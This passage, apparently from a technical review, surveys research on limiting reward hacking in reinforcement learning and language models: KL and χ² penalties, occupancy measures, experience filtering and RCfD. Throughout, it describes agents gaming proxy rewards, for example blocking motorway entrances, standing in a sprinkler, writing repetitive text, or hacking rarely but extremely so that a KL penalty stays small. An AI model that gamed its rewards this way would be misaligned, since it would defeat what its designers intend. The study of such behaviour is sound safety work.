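Staying close to even a perfect reference policy may not prevent reward hacking if the reward's errors can be large enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) splits the proxy reward into the true value of an outcome plus an error. Whether staying close helps depends on how quickly very large errors become rare under the reference policy. The error is heavy-tailed if they become rare more slowly than any decaying exponential function.

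Suppose an agent behaves like the reference policy, except that with probability 10/t it produces an answer with a reward above t. This raises its average reward by roughly 10 or more, however large t is. The table compares the agent's KL divergence from the reference policy in a heavy-tailed case, where the reference policy's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³, and a light-tailed case, where that probability is exp(−t).

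| Reward threshold t | How often the agent exceeds it | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

If the reward has a heavy tail, the agent can keep the KL penalty arbitrarily small, however high the average reward, by hacking less often but more extremely. Nearly all its answers then come from the reference policy, so their true value hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

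More encouragingly, they prove that the penalised agent's true value grows without limit as λ shrinks towards zero, provided that the error and the true value are light-tailed and independent, and that the true value has no upper limit.

Kwa and colleagues tested which case applies in practice by using two open reward models to score tens of thousands of texts, some random and some written by a chat model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one set was ambiguous. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores. An agent that produced the best of these 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the chat model but gain only about 0.02 in average reward. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, so rarer and larger errors remain possible.

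Light-tailed errors alone don't explain the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the independence assumption fails. Suppose a reward model scores excellent and terrible answers exactly but makes large random errors on mediocre ones. The highest scores will then go mostly to mediocre answers, even though the errors are light-tailed and average to zero.

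Even with a heavy tail, training may not find the rare, enormous hacks, because they are only one way to score well under a fixed penalty. Kwa and colleagues think the danger is greater when designers cap the KL divergence or keep adjusting λ to hold it at a target. A bounded reward avoids the problem, and right-or-wrong rewards in mathematics are bounded. But bounding a reward can introduce new errors. For example, clipping a trading agent's profits and losses removes its incentive to keep losses from growing past the limit.

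### Comparing where the agent ends up

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, recommend two changes to the penalty. They compare occupancy measures, as POfD does, instead of action probabilities, and they replace KL with the χ² (chi-squared) divergence. The χ² divergence takes the ratio of the agent's visit frequency to the reference policy's for each state-action pair, subtracts one, and averages the result over the pairs the agent visits. KL averages the logarithm of the same ratio. If the agent visits a pair 1,000 times as often as the reference policy does, that pair's term is 999 in the χ² average but only log 1,000, or about 6.9, in KL.

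One theory of reward hacking assumes that the proxy and true rewards have a positive correlation r across the situations the reference policy encounters. In this theory, reward hacking occurs when an agent that optimises the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

If both rewards are scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the proxy equals r times the true reward plus an error, which has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). Changing the policy can raise the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². If the proxy rises by more than the error could have contributed, the true reward must have risen too:

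rise in true reward ≥ (1/r) · [ rise in proxy − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ].

For example, with a correlation r of 0.8 and a χ² divergence of 1, any rise in the proxy above 0.6 standard deviations guarantees an improvement. The theorem also suggests a penalty weight of √(1 − r²) times the standard deviation of the proxy reward. Designers can't calculate this weight exactly, because r depends on the true reward.

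The χ² divergence also prevents rare hacks with enormous rewards, as long as the reward's variance is finite. In the heavy-tailed example, √χ² rises from 100 to 316 to 10,000 down the table, while the KL divergence falls towards zero. Kwa and colleagues point out that their result also applies to KL between occupancy measures, so switching to occupancy measures while keeping KL would not be enough.

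Occupancy matters most in long tasks, where small changes in action can add up. Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a program that doses insulin and whose proxy reward puts too much weight on the drug's cost. The program might give only slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step, but the patient's glucose would drift far outside the healthy range. A penalty on the average difference in actions would be small, but a penalty on occupancy would be large because it compares the glucose levels themselves.

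They tested the penalties on insulin dosing and four other tasks:

- In traffic control, the proxy was average speed and the true goal was shorter journeys. Without a penalty, the controlled cars blocked motorway entrances so that traffic already on the motorway could go faster.
- In pandemic control, the proxy ignored the political cost of some restrictions.
- In a small grid world, a robot watered tomatoes but could also stand in a sprinkler that made every tomato look watered.
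- In training a chatbot, a small reward model was the proxy and a larger one stood in for the truth.

Each task had a trusted policy as its reference, which was not always trained to imitate people. In traffic, for instance, the reference policy came from a standard model of human driving. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with the best weight for each penalty. Traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

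| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin | Tomatoes | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
| χ² on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 | 16.94 |
| KL on state-action occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 | same as on actions |
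| χ² on state-action occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | same as on actions |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 | not tested |

Every penalty prevented the collapse caused by optimising the proxy alone. On insulin and the pandemic, however, agents trained with penalties on actions performed about as well as they had at the start. The χ² occupancy penalty closed 86% of the gap between the reference policy and training on the true reward for insulin, but only 11% for the pandemic. The table also overstates how well all the penalties would work in practice, because it shows results for the weights that gave the highest true reward, which designers couldn't normally measure. Laidlaw and colleagues found, though, that χ² and occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of weights.

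For the chatbot, each answer is a single decision, so penalties on actions and occupancy are the same. The χ² penalty was only slightly better than KL, but its results varied less between runs. Laidlaw and colleagues expected the choice between penalising actions and penalising occupancy to matter more once language models learned from long conversations or tool use.

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested whether occupancy penalties can separate hacking from real improvement. In four grid worlds, they trained a hacking policy on the proxy reward and a desired policy on the true reward. They also trained a safe policy in versions of these worlds without the hack, and used it as the reference. They checked whether any positive λ gave the desired policy the highest penalised score of the three.

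λ must be small enough for the desired policy to beat the safe one, and usually must also be large enough for it to beat the hacking one. Suppose the safe policy earns a proxy reward of 1 at a distance of 0 from the reference, the desired policy earns 3 at a distance of 2, and the hacking policy earns 10 at a distance of 4. The desired policy beats the safe one only if λ is below 1 and the hacking one only if λ is above 3.5, so no λ works. If the hacking policy were at a distance of 12, any λ between 0.7 and 1 would work.

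The table shows the percentage of ten seeds for which a suitable weight existed. Opryshko and colleagues derived two kinds of policy from the learned Q-values. One chose actions with probabilities that rose with their Q-values, and the other nearly always chose the action with the highest Q-value.

| Policy and distance | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
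| Graded probabilities, √χ² | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Graded probabilities, KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Nearly always the best action, √χ² | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| Nearly always the best action, KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

A suitable weight existed in only 42 of the 160 cases. In the other 118, any weight strong enough to make hacking unattractive also made the desired policy score worse than staying put.

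These results show that a safe reference policy can be too far from good behaviour for any single penalty weight to lead the agent there. They don't show that an agent trained with the penalty would hack, because Opryshko and colleagues only scored three policies they had already trained. Training could find a fourth that does better than the safe policy without hacking, though not as well as the desired one. Laidlaw and colleagues found such improvements, including in a version of the tomato game, and their theorem doesn't guarantee the best possible policy. The two studies also used different reference policies.

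Opryshko and colleagues propose filtering the agent's experience instead. Their method predicts what the agent would learn with and without a new piece of experience, and discards it if learning from it would be worse according to the agent's current value estimates. In their tests, this worked about as well as training on the true reward. However, the method needs initial data without hacking, and it fails if the learned reward already favours the hack.

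### Aiming for the demonstrations' reward

All the methods so far leave the agent trying to raise a faulty reward and restrict how far it can go. Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, change the target instead. For each prompt, their method, Reward Calibration from Demonstration (RCfD), gives the language model a reward of

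−(proxy reward of its answer − proxy reward of the demonstration)².

If the demonstration scores 4, an answer that scores 6 is penalised as much as one that scores 2. The model therefore has no incentive to seek extreme scores, but it can still write something completely different from the demonstration. A likelihood penalty would push it towards the demonstration's wording.

In the first experiment, the proxy reward was the average log-probability that a frozen language model assigned to each token of a text. Models trained to maximise it wrote repetitive nonsense to which the frozen model assigned high probability. Models trained by supervised fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles wrote text that scored worse as it grew longer. RCfD kept the score close to that of human text, even in texts longer than those used in training.

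In the second experiment, the model completed film reviews and a sentiment classifier rewarded positive ones. Without a penalty, the model earned nearly the maximum reward, but another language model rated its reviews close to zero for naturalness. A KL penalty fixed this when Rita and colleagues tuned its weight carefully, although small changes in the weight greatly altered the model's behaviour. RCfD needed no such tuning, and its reviews were about as natural as those from supervised fine-tuning and more reliably positive.

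The third experiment, on summarising Reddit posts, reveals the most about the method's limits. Its demonstrations were summaries that annotators had preferred to an alternative.

| Training | Average proxy reward | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.14 | 40 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.03 | 44 |
| Proxy reward alone | 5.64 | 95 |
| Proxy reward with a tuned KL penalty | 3.92 | 136 |
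| RCfD | 4.17 | 138 |
| Proxy reward with a tuned length penalty | 4.68 | 50 |
| RCfD with length as a second target | 4.23 | 39 |

RCfD matched the demonstrations' reward, but its summaries were more than three times as long as the demonstrations. It matched their length only after the researchers made length a second target. A model can reach the demonstrations' score by very different means, including a hack, so RCfD controls only what the designers chose to measure. Its advantage was that the demonstrations set both targets automatically, whereas the ordinary method required searching for the right balance between reward and length.

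Summarisation was also a weak test of whether RCfD prevents reward hacking, because training on the proxy reward alone didn't visibly corrupt the summaries. Rita and colleagues attribute this to a good reward model. RCfD needs a demonstration for every training prompt, and it discourages a model from scoring above its demonstrators even when the higher score reflects a better answer.
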